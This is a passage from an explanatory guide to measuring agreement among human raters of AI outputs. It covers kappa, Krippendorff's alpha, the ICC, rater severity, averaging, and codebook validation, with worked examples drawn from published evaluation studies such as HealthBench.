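D_o is the average disagreement between scores given to the same output. D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the study, whichever outputs they belong to. For the ten outputs above, alpha is 0.54, slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa because alpha includes a small correction for sample size. When scores are missing, alpha uses the remaining pairs and ignores outputs with only one score. Alpha therefore suits studies in which each rater scores only some of the outputs. However, if raters skip the outputs they find hard, alpha will reflect agreement only on the easier ones.

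For two raters who score every output on unordered categories, alpha and Cohen's kappa are usually close but differ when one rater is stricter, although James states that they are equivalent. Suppose A passes 80 of 100 outputs, including all 50 that B passes. Observed agreement is 0.70, Cohen's kappa is 0.40 and alpha is 0.34. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate. When those rates differ, this gives a lower chance agreement than pooling them would, and therefore a higher score for the same observed agreement. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa pool the rates, so they count a difference in strictness fully as disagreement. Pooling seems the better choice when a study treats its raters as interchangeable.

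All these methods, in their basic form, treat any mismatch as equally bad. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 would count as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa corrects this by giving each disagreement a weight that grows with its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of weight × observed share) ÷ (sum of weight × share expected by chance)

Linear weights equal the distance between the two grades, and quadratic weights equal that distance squared. The next example uses invented scores on a three-point scale.

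| Invented scores | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| A: 2 | 7 | 30 | 7 |
| A: 3 | 1 | 7 | 20 |

The raters give the same score to 70 of the 100 outputs and differ by two points on only two. Ordinary kappa is 0.54, linear-weighted kappa is 0.60 and quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.68. All three values come from the same scores, so a paper that reports a weighted kappa has to name the weights. Krippendorff's alpha can also give partial credit for near misses, depending on how the researcher defines the distance between two scores.

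For numerical scores, the counterpart is the intraclass correlation (ICC) from the first section:

ICC = variance between outputs ÷ (variance between outputs + variance between raters + remaining variance)

The variance between raters comes from some people scoring higher than others overall. One version of the ICC leaves this variance out and measures only consistency. If B always gives one point less than A, the consistency version and an ordinary correlation are both 1, while the version above is lower. Consistency is enough for ranking outputs if the same raters score all of them, but not for deciding whether each output passes a fixed mark. The ICC also has separate versions for one rater's scores and for the average of several raters' scores.

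| Design | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters, yes/no or unordered categories, no missing scores | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters, ordered grades, no missing scores | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories, equal number of scores per output | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any number of raters, any scale, some scores missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores | ICC |

These designs overlap. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that quadratic-weighted kappa is an estimate of the ICC, and *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this. In that study, two specialist doctors rated 180 chatbot answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the ICC and quadratic-weighted kappa were identical to two decimal places on every quality.

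The study also shows that numerical scores are subject to the prevalence effect. The doctors gave identical scores to 95% of answers for accuracy and 86% for completeness, yet the ICC was 0.79 for both. Most answers received the top score for accuracy, which left so little variance between answers that a few one-point differences lowered the ICC considerably.

### A real case

In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour their own writing when grading. As a benchmark, they collected human ratings of 5,364 outputs from nine models answering 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each output on six qualities. The table gives the share of outputs on which all three chose the same score, followed by Krippendorff's alpha.

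| Quality | Points on scale | All three agree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Helpfulness | 7 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Logical correctness | 3 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Conciseness | 5 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness | 5 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Logical robustness | 5 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Average | | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The two measures rank the criteria in almost opposite order. Raters matched least often on completeness and helpfulness, which have the highest alphas. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute the low alphas to known problems with chance-corrected coefficients in highly skewed data, and cite the 81% average as evidence of good agreement. Most outputs were good, so the data are indeed skewed. Shorter scales also raise raw agreement, as the previous section noted.

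But another check in the paper suggests that the low alphas shouldn't be dismissed. A separate, more experienced team rated 210 of the outputs, with three people rating each one. The original raters' conciseness scores fell within the range of the experts' scores 95% of the time, but the two teams' average scores correlated at only 0.12. For helpfulness, the scores fell within the range less often, at 84%, but the correlation was 0.56. Both teams evidently thought that most outputs were concise but disagreed about which ones were less concise.

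A narrow spread of scores lowers correlations as well as alpha, so the correlations aren't fully independent evidence. Still, a study that compares nine fairly good models depends on small differences between outputs, and the conciseness ratings seem to contain little information about those differences. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability among the human raters could inflate their estimates of how much models favour their own outputs.

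### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often describe coefficients in words using a scale Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These divisions have no experimental basis, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged they were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline. Altman later renamed "substantial" to "good" and "almost perfect" to "very good". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prefers Altman's wording but calls both versions only a guide.

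Landis and Koch's boundaries have since come to be used as pass marks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses two of them, describing kappas above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, which is a stricter interpretation than Landis and Koch's.

The usual limits for Krippendorff's alpha come from his textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. Researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. They would have to discard the ratings for all six qualities in *Play Favorites*. These limits are also conventions, but they come with the sensible principle that the minimum should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. A criterion for unsafe medical advice should need a higher alpha than one for tone.

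A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for a study's design. The two samples at the start of this section both have 92% agreement, but one is "fair" and the other "almost perfect". The clarity scores in the three-by-three table are "moderate" with ordinary kappa and "substantial" with quadratic weights. The number of categories matters too. If two raters are each right 85% of the time, and all categories are equally common, kappa will be about 0.49 with two categories and 0.66 with five. The labels don't transfer to AC1 because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. James describes proposals to drop universal cut-offs for subjective tasks and use benchmarks based on replication instead, which takes more work but at least compares similar things.

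### One figure for a whole checklist

The previous section showed that pooling answers to easy and hard questions can produce a high kappa even from random raters. Pooling can also hide poor agreement on one criterion among good agreement on the others. Suppose two raters score 100 outputs on a checklist of four criteria. On three criteria, the scores look like the second sample above, with a kappa of 0.84. On the fourth, "contains no unsafe advice", both raters pass 88 outputs, and each fails six that the other passes, so they never agree that an output is unsafe.

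| Criterion (invented example) | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three balanced criteria, each | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Contains no unsafe advice | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| All 400 pairs of scores in one table | 0.91 | 0.81 |

A paper that reported only the last row could claim "almost perfect" agreement. Averaging observed and chance agreement over the four criteria before calculating kappa barely helps, because it still gives 0.78.

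Menzner and Leidner explain why this second method fails. They prove that the result is a weighted average of the coefficients for the separate criteria, and that each criterion's weight is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is its share of "yes" scores. A criterion with half "yes" scores has a weight of 0.50, while the safety criterion, with 94% "yes", has a weight of 0.11 and contributes only 7% of the total, although it may be the most important criterion. The average will therefore hide disagreements on criteria for rare, serious failures.

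AC1 has the opposite bias. In a small worked example, Menzner and Leidner had three people label four news sentences with any of 31 types of bias. The pooled kappa-type coefficient was 0.23, while AC1 was 0.90. But no one had used 20 of the 31 types, and without those AC1 fell to 0.65, while the kappa-type coefficient stayed at 0.23. A researcher could therefore raise a pooled AC1 by adding faults to the checklist that never occur in the texts. The labels were also so rare that AC1 across all 31 types could not have been lower than 0.83 however much the three people disagreed, which makes 0.90 much less impressive. The pooled figures also hide differences between types, whose results ranged from −0.13 for political bias to 1.00 for faulty analogy, although four sentences are far too few for conclusions about these types, as Menzner and Leidner say.

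Pooling over raters carries a similar risk. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, the overall kappa of 0.74 combines results from three pairs of coders, whose separate kappas were 0.90, 0.83 and 0.47. Each pair coded only 40 articles, so the lowest figure is very uncertain, but it is still a reason to look at what those two coders did differently.

Menzner and Leidner recommend that researchers choose their main coefficient before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the most flattering one. They also recommend reporting the number of outputs and raters, the observed agreement, and the prevalence and agreement for each criterion. For a yes/no checklist, this means a table with one row per criterion, listing percent agreement, the share of "yes" scores, kappa or alpha, and separate agreement on "yes" and "no". Readers can then tell whether a low coefficient comes from frequent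 disagreement or from a few disputed failures.

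## Why raters disagree and how much averaging helps

An agreement coefficient measures how much raters disagree but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If one rater is stricter than the rest, the team can adjust that rater's scores. If raters want different things from an output, the team may have to rewrite the criterion or accept the disagreement. If raters make random errors, averaging several raters' scores will help.

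### Four reasons why scores differ

Suppose a team collects scores from 1 to 5 for the completeness of many replies to the headache question. Some of the variation in those scores reflects real differences in completeness, which the team wants to measure. The rest comes from the raters. One rater may be more severe than another and give lower scores to everything. Two raters who are equally severe overall may still differ over particular replies, perhaps because one cares most about doses and the other about emergency care. This is called a rater-by-output difference. The same rater might also score the same reply differently a week later, because of tiredness, a missed sentence or a change of mind.

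If these influences are independent of one another, their variances add up:

variance of scores = real differences between outputs + rater severity + rater-by-output differences + inconsistency over time

Generalizability theory is a set of methods for estimating the terms on the right. Classical test theory, by contrast, treats all error as a single quantity (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*). A researcher runs a generalizability study (G-study) to estimate how much each source contributes. A decision study (D-study) then uses those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be under another design, such as one with more raters.

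A small invented example shows how the estimates work. Two raters score four replies for completeness.

| Reply (invented scores) | Rater A | Rater B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The calculation starts with sums of squares, for which *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives the formulas. For the replies, the researcher squares the distance of each reply's mean from the overall mean, adds the results and multiplies by the number of raters, which gives 2 × (1.5² + 0 + 0 + 1.5²) = 9. For the raters, the same method gives 4 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 2. The squared distances of all eight scores from the overall mean add up to 12, so 1 is left over. Dividing these three sums by their degrees of freedom (3, 1 and 3) gives mean squares of 3, 2 and 0.33. Then

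variance between outputs = (3 − 0.33) ÷ 2 raters = 1.33

variance between raters = (2 − 0.33) ÷ 4 replies = 0.42

remaining variance = 0.33

The subtraction is necessary because the leftover variation would make the means differ a little even if all the replies were equally good. Real differences between replies account for 64% of the total variance, severity for 20% and the leftover variation for 16%.

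The remainder comes from replies 2 and 3. Rater A scores one point higher than B on average, but scored reply 2 two points higher and reply 3 the same. This could be a lasting difference of opinion or a slip by either rater. With one score per rater for each reply, no calculation can separate the two, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains, so the raters would have to score the same replies again.

Which of these terms count as error depends on how the team will use the scores. A rater's severity, for instance, matters when scores are compared with a fixed pass mark, but not when the same raters score everything being ranked. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on psychophysiological measurements, argues more generally that reliability always depends on the conditions a researcher wants to generalise to. Comparing whole chatbots adds another source of error, because a different set of questions might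 favour a different chatbot. Song and colleagues had a similar problem with students' essays, so they had each of their 30 students write four texts and treated both the writing task and the rater as sources of error.

### Strict and lenient raters

Severity is the easiest of the rater effects to correct, because it pushes all of a person's scores in one direction. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, use a method from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the outputs and the severity of the raters together. For a yes/no criterion it comes down to

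log-odds of "yes" = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of "yes" to the chance of "no". If an output's quality exceeds the criterion's difficulty by 1, a rater with a severity of 0 will say "yes" 73% of the time, and one with a severity of 1 will say it 50% of the time. On a longer scale, the equation applies to each step from one grade to the next and has an extra term for how readily the rater takes that step. The extra terms can also be used to identify raters who avoid the ends of the scale, a habit called centrality. The word "severe" can be confusing, because in *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to ratings of hate speech, the severe raters are those least willing to call a comment hateful.

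The model works only if the raters' assignments overlap. If rater A scores only chatbot X and rater B scores only chatbot Y, a low average for Y could mean that Y is worse or that B is stricter, and statistical analysis can't determine which.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored news summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. Most raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. T5 was the best language model by raw averages. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries.

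The new ranking is less certain than the finding that raters differ. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a strict rater would have lowered every model's average by about the same amount. Correcting for severity alone should therefore have changed the order very little. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model for each source of summaries because they could not estimate a joint one, and separately fitted scales may not share a zero point. The researchers describe the results as a proof of concept.

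Correlation doesn't show whether a rater is harsh or generous, because it ignores a constant difference between two sets of scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that language models grading essays differed in average severity by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Their severity also seemed to vary with essay quality, in which case adjusting scores by a fixed number of points would not fully correct it.

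### Raters who disagree with themselves

Researchers rarely ask a person to score the same output twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with their own earlier answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found no such figures for the human ratings in existing benchmarks. They also found that model graders often give different judgments when they repeat a task.

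Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a comment was offensive, and then label them again two weeks later. Two different people chose different labels 33.3% of the time, and the same person changed their own label 25.8% of the time. By this rough count, more than three quarters of the disagreement between people would have appeared even if one person had done the work twice. The share may well be lower for checklist ratings, because the researchers chose texts that earlier raters had disputed, and crowdworkers may pay less attention than specialists.

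Experienced raters seem to agree more with their own earlier scores. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and several students scored the same set of answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's weighted kappa with their own earlier scores was 0.82. For the least consistent student, the 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 0.68. Self-agreement also depends on the time between scorings, because a rater who scores an output again on the same day may remember the first score. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which self-agreement fell as the gap grew.

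However, raters may have good reason to change a score. In the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than either person's correlation with their own first scores, presumably because they had come to a more similar understanding of the scale. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters went back over translations in which they had already marked the errors. On average they ended up with more errors marked, mostly because they had overlooked some the first time. For criteria that depend on spotting a fault, such as unsafe advice, a second reading may therefore help more than its effect on random noise would suggest.

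### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest analysis of this kind for checklist ratings of AI text. It covers 60,896 judgments from HealthBench, a dataset for testing medical AI. In each judgment, one of 186 physicians decided whether a chatbot's response met a particular criterion from a set of 34. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response in one conversation. Most cases were judged by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

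Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance of the yes/no labels into three parts. The physician's identity explained 2.4%, so a few harsh or lenient physicians did not cause most of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8%, which means some criteria were easier to meet than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

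They looked for features that might predict disagreement and found three with some effect. The first was evaluative wording. Physicians disagreed somewhat more on criteria that required a value judgment than on those about a fact or a procedure, but a statistical model combining this feature with the lengths of the criterion and the response explained only 1.2% of the disagreement. The measure of wording was also not very reliable, since it came from three language models that agreed only moderately on which criteria were evaluative.

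Missing context had a clearer effect. A separate group process among physicians had already tagged many of the conversations by type of uncertainty.

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases disputed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty that more information would not remove | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference to the odds of disagreement, while missing information was associated with more than double the odds. Raters might therefore agree more if test questions included more information. But the tags explained only 3.4% of the disagreement, and the comparison doesn't prove that missing context was the cause. Vague questions may also produce responses of more mixed quality, which is itself a source of disagreement.

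Physicians disagreed most about borderline responses. They disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates (below 50%), but on only 1.9% where the pass rate was above 94%. Part of this gap arises because the pass rates came from the same judgments as the disagreements, and two people who nearly always say "yes" can rarely disagree. When Borgohain and Mariathas excluded each case when measuring its quality, quality explained about 3% of the disagreement.

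The remaining 81.8% is the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as the sum of "pattern noise", meaning rater-by-output differences, and "occasion noise", meaning inconsistency over time. Both terms come from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. This interpretation can't be quite right, because the statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. If one response mentions emergency care and another doesn't, the difference between their labels ends up in the residual even if every physician notices.

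The published figures allow a rough check that Borgohain and Mariathas don't make. Two physicians who judged the same case gave different answers about 22% of the time. The overall pass rate was 77%, so two labels picked at random from the whole dataset would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement is then about

1 − 0.22 ÷ (2 × 0.77 × 0.23) = 0.38

If the whole residual were noise, two physicians would have disagreed on about 30% of cases, but they disagreed on 22%. The figure of 0.38 means that about 38% of the label variance comes from differences between cases that physicians both recognise. The criterion accounts for 16 of those 38 percentage points, and real differences between responses judged on the same criterion account for the other 22 or so.

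| Source of variance in HealthBench labels | Published figure | With the rough estimate for cases |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 16% |
| Physician severity | 2.4% | 2% |
| Differences between cases on the same criterion | in the residual | about 22% |
| Disagreement over particular cases, and inconsistency over time | in the residual | about 60% |

So a little over a quarter of the residual is not noise. The main finding still holds, because disagreement over particular cases is still by far the largest part. But the correction matters when comparing HealthBench with another medical evaluation, where clinicians had an ICC of 0.43. The comparable HealthBench figure is roughly 0.38, which is not far off. Borgohain and Mariathas instead compare the 0.43 with their own 2.4% and call it "substantially higher", but the 2.4% is the share of variance due to severity, where a low value is good,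 while the 0.43 is a measure of agreement, where a high value is good.

Even 0.38 overstates agreement for some purposes, because part of it comes from physicians agreeing that certain criteria are easy. Among responses judged on the same criterion, real differences account for only about 22 ÷ 84, or 0.26, of the variance.

No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the remaining 60% is inconsistency over time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it could be a large share, citing a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. For one difficult category, the pathologists repeated their original diagnosis only 53% of the time. The size of this share matters because averaging can reduce inconsistency over time, but better criteria can't do much about it.

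### One rater or the average of several

Averaging works because real differences between outputs stay the same however many people score them, while independent errors partly cancel out. If K raters score every output, the error variance in their mean is 1/K of what it is for one rater. The ICC is therefore higher for the mean than for one rater's scores:

single-rater ICC = output variance ÷ (output variance + error variance)

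average-rater ICC = output variance ÷ (output variance + error variance ÷ K)

The Spearman–Brown formula converts the first into the second:

average-rater ICC = K × single-rater ICC ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × single-rater ICC)

If a single rater's ICC is 0.50, the average of three raters has an ICC of 3 × 0.50 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75. Each additional rater improves it by less.

| ICC for one rater | Two raters | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
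|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters score confident-sounding text too highly, averaging their scores will make the result look more precise without reducing that shared error. Averaging three scores from the same person would reduce only that person's inconsistency, not the effects of their severity or personal preferences.

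Papers often identify the type of ICC with two numbers in brackets, such as ICC(2,3). A first number of 1 means each output may have had different raters, so severity can't be separated from other error. A 2 means the same raters scored every output and the researcher regards them as a sample from a larger pool. A 3 means the researcher is interested only in those raters. The second number is how many raters' scores the researcher averaged, and is 1 for a single rater. Papers also need to state whether the ICC measures absolute agreement or only consistency. In the example above, the single-rater ICC is 0.64 for absolute agreement, which counts severity as error, and 0.80 for consistency.

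*Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both single-rater and average-rater agreement, which is good practice. Neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder is a rare autoimmune disease that attacks the optic nerves and spinal cord. Three specialists scored 120 answers about the disease, 20 from each of six chatbots, on five qualities.

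| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.759 | 0.904 |
| Safety | 0.678 | 0.863 |
| Accuracy | 0.640 | 0.842 |
| Readability | 0.576 | 0.803 |
| Humanity | 0.535 | 0.775 |

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts every value in the last column exactly from the value in the column before it, so the two columns are the same evidence. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe the earlier column as "moderate to good" and the last as "excellent".

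The paper's figures also allow an estimate of how much the raters differed in severity. It gives a Cronbach's alpha for each quality, which must measure consistency among the raters. Differences in severity lower the ICC but don't affect this version of alpha. The alphas are only slightly higher than the average-rater ICCs (0.859 against 0.842 for accuracy, for instance). These gaps imply that severity accounts for between about 1% and 6% of the variance, depending on the quality, which is close to the 2.4% in HealthBench. In both studies, trained medical specialists were about equally strict overall and differed mainly over particular answers.

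A paper that reports only the average-rater ICC can make its raters look much more reliable than they are individually. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026), three rheumatologists scored 140 informed-consent texts, half written by a language model and half by physicians, on a checklist of 13 criteria. The paper reports an average-rater ICC, ICC(2,3), for each criterion, ranging from 0.53 to 0.98. Nine of the 13 reached 0.70, the level the researchers had set for good reliability.

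The Spearman–Brown formula also works in reverse:

single-rater ICC = average-rater ICC ÷ (K − (K − 1) × average-rater ICC)

For the weakest criterion, this gives a single-rater ICC of 0.53 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.53) = 0.27. If one rheumatologist had scored the texts, about a quarter of the variance on that criterion would have reflected real differences between the texts. A criterion could reach 0.70 for the average of three raters with a single-rater ICC of 0.44. If Xie and colleagues had required 0.70 from a single rater, only three of the 13 criteria would have passed.

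It was reasonable for Xie and colleagues to calculate the average-rater value, because all three raters scored every text and the study's conclusions rest on their combined scores. They also named the type of ICC, so a reader can work out the single-rater reliability. But a hospital that adopted the checklist and had one physician review each draft would get that lower reliability, and so would a researcher who used one rater and cited the study as proof that one is enough.

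The highest ICCs also call for caution because a large difference between the texts being rated raises the ICC. On treatment alternatives, the model's texts had a median score of 5 and the physicians' texts a median of 1. Agreement about such a large difference is weak evidence that the same raters could tell a good draft by the model from a slightly better one.

### When disagreement is information

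Averaging treats the difference between two raters as error around a correct score. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumes a correct score exists. For some criteria, there may not be one. One patient may find a blunt reply reassuring while another finds it cold, and neither has misread it. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all be right. On this view, a reply that gets three 1s and three 5s for empathy differs greatly from one that gets six 3s, and a dataset that keeps only the average of 3 loses the most useful finding.

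Even when raters disagree, a decision still needs one answer. A company has to choose one chatbot or the other, and a hospital has to use a leaflet or reject it. Some disagreement is also error. A reply that recommends 6 grams of paracetamol a day is dangerous even if one rater passes it, and recording that rater's score as a valid perspective would be wrong. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) accept that people can reasonably choose different labels, but try to separate this variation from mistakes.

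Abercrombie and colleagues propose using raters' self-consistency to work out why they disagree. If people disagree with one another but repeat their own answers weeks later, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the text is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless. The idea is sensible, but their own experiment didn't confirm it. Two experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, and these categories had no detectable relationship with how consistent the raters had been. Agreement between the experts was also low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. The researchers had expected judging offensiveness or sentiment to be more subjective than tasks about grammar and logic, but it did not turn out to be.

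The two positions can be reconciled, because a team can keep every individual score and still calculate one result from them. The team has to choose a rule for combining the scores, and different criteria may call for different rules. An average is reasonable for clarity. For empathy, the share of raters who found a reply cold may be more useful. For unsafe advice, a team might send an output for review if any rater objects, though this produces more false alarms. If each of three raters wrongly objects to 5% of safe outputs, independently of the others, about 14% of safe outputs will go to review.

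Keeping each rater's score helps little when each output has only two. In HealthBench, exactly two physicians rated 94.1% of cases, so nearly every disagreement was one against one. Such a split can't show whether one physician made a mistake, whether physicians are evenly divided, or whether nine out of ten would agree with one of the two.

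## Using agreement to validate a coding scheme

In HealthBench, physicians applied criteria that someone else had written. Researchers who study a new kind of AI behaviour often can't start with such a list, because they don't know what they will find. They read some outputs, sort what they notice into categories called codes, and write a coding scheme, or codebook, so that others can apply the same codes. Agreement between coders tests the codebook as well as the coders. If two careful people follow the same definitions and still label texts differently, the definitions are probably unclear.

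### Writing the codebook

In an invented example, a team has 1,000 chatbot replies to health questions and wants to know how chatbots avoid giving an answer. They first read 40 replies from different chatbots and on different topics, to see as many kinds of avoidance as possible. They then draft three codes: "refers the user elsewhere", "answers a different question" and "plays down the worry".

Each code then needs a definition, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. Borderline examples are the most useful, because coders seldom disagree about clear cases. Suppose a reply fully explains a headache and ends with advice to see a doctor if the pain lasts. The team decides that this isn't avoidance, because the user got an answer, and adds the reply to the codebook as a negative example, along with the reason.

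In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) built a codebook this way from the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm linked to chatbot use. Each code has up to 12 positive and negative examples, with reasons. One code covers messages in which the chatbot restates what the user said. It can apply to a poem the chatbot addresses to the user but not to one it drafts for the user to send to someone else, a rule few people would think of before coming across such a poem.

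Without concrete examples, coders may rate a quality that is easier to see than the one they were asked to judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in language models, which may respond to fluency or promotional language when a definition is vague. Human coders presumably do the same.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, tried to recover the unwritten rules behind existing human ratings. In one example, people had rated the complexity of short stories from 1 to 5, with only a vague sentence defining each grade. A language model wrote several lines of reasoning about each story, each ending in a rating, and the researchers kept only those that matched the human rating. A model then condensed these into step-by-step instructions and a fuller description of each grade. The new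 guide settles some borderline cases. For instance, a story that attempts several layers of ideas counts as more complex even if it doesn't fully develop them.

Models agreed more with one another and with people when they used the refined guides. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether human raters would also agree more. Reasoning that leads to the same rating a person gave may differ from the reasoning that person used, so a team that uses this method should check the new rules with its coders.

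Before the test, the coders practise on outputs from the first sample, compare their answers and ask questions. Their scores from this stage don't count as evidence of agreement.

### Testing it on new outputs

Two coders now label a new set of replies without seeing each other's answers or, if possible, knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The team calculates agreement separately for each code, because overall agreement can be high even when agreement on one code is poor. They then examine the disagreements.

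Some disagreements are mistakes. Moore and colleagues found that one of three coders had marked a chatbot's plea to put down a knife as discouraging violence against others, although the message seemed to be about self-harm. Others come from unclear cases. Coders disagreed about whether a message about resurrection encouraged suicide, because it wasn't clear that the user was the one to be resurrected. A reminder may be enough to correct a mistake, but the team needs to add a rule or example to settle an unclear case. The team can also merge two codes that coders keep confusing and drop a code that stays unreliable.

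*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to users with suicidal thoughts, dropped codes because agreement was too low. A language model coded the replies, and a person labelled 111 of the replies without seeing the model's codes. The researchers analysed only codes with a kappa above 0.60. They excluded the type of person or service that a reply recommended (0.54) and whether the reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot (0.28). They had particularly wanted to study the second behaviour and had included extra examples of it. Because they compared one person with one model, it isn't possible to tell from the low kappa whether the definition was unclear or the model applied it badly.

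After revising the codebook, the team needs to test it on new outputs. If the coders relabel the old ones, their agreement will be too high, because the team wrote the new rules to settle those cases. Suppose two coders each apply a yes/no code to half of 50 outputs and disagree on 10, for a kappa of 0.60. The team adds a rule for each disagreement, the coders relabel the same 50 outputs, and kappa rises to 1. But some of the rules may apply only to the output that prompted them. If the rules prevent four in ten disagreements on new outputs, the coders will agree on 44 of the next 50, and kappa will be 0.76.

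Agreement measured after discussion has a similar flaw. Coders who talk until they settle every case will agree on everything, however unclear the codebook is. Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, describes how power differences, pressure to conform and trading concessions can produce a false consensus. Discussion is still a good way to choose the final label for a disputed output, provided the team has already calculated agreement from the original labels. Roberts (2019) observes that many qualitative studies report little or nothing about how they established reliability, so readers can't always tell whether agreement was calculated before or after discussion.

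### Coding the rest of the corpus

Once coders agree well enough on new outputs, they can divide up the remaining texts, with one coder per text. If the invented team double-codes 100 of its 1,000 replies, it needs 1,100 readings instead of the 2,000 it would take to double-code them all.

A coder's interpretation of a code can change gradually over weeks of work, which is called coder drift. Someone who has read hundreds of evasive replies may stop noticing mild evasion. One check is to have a second coder label a few outputs from each batch, such as 20 in every 200, without telling the first coder which ones. This won't reveal drift if both coders change in the same direction, as they might if they discuss the work every day. The team can also mix in some outputs from the original test and compare the new labels with the old. Coders sometimes contradict themselves at random, so a few changed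 labels don't prove drift, but a run of changes in one direction suggests it.

Coding the outputs in random order also helps. If a coder labels all of chatbot X's replies in March and all of chatbot Y's in May, drift in how the coder applies the labels can look like a difference between the chatbots. Random order spreads that drift about equally across both.

Later outputs may also contain something the codebook doesn't cover. If the team changes a definition halfway through, it has to recode the earlier outputs or accept that its counts mix two definitions. Projects that collect texts in several waves are especially likely to have this problem. *Process guidelines for establishing Intercoder Reliability in qualitative studies* describes repeated efforts to improve agreement during one such project, an HIV prevention trial with young women in South Africa.

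### How little a small check proves

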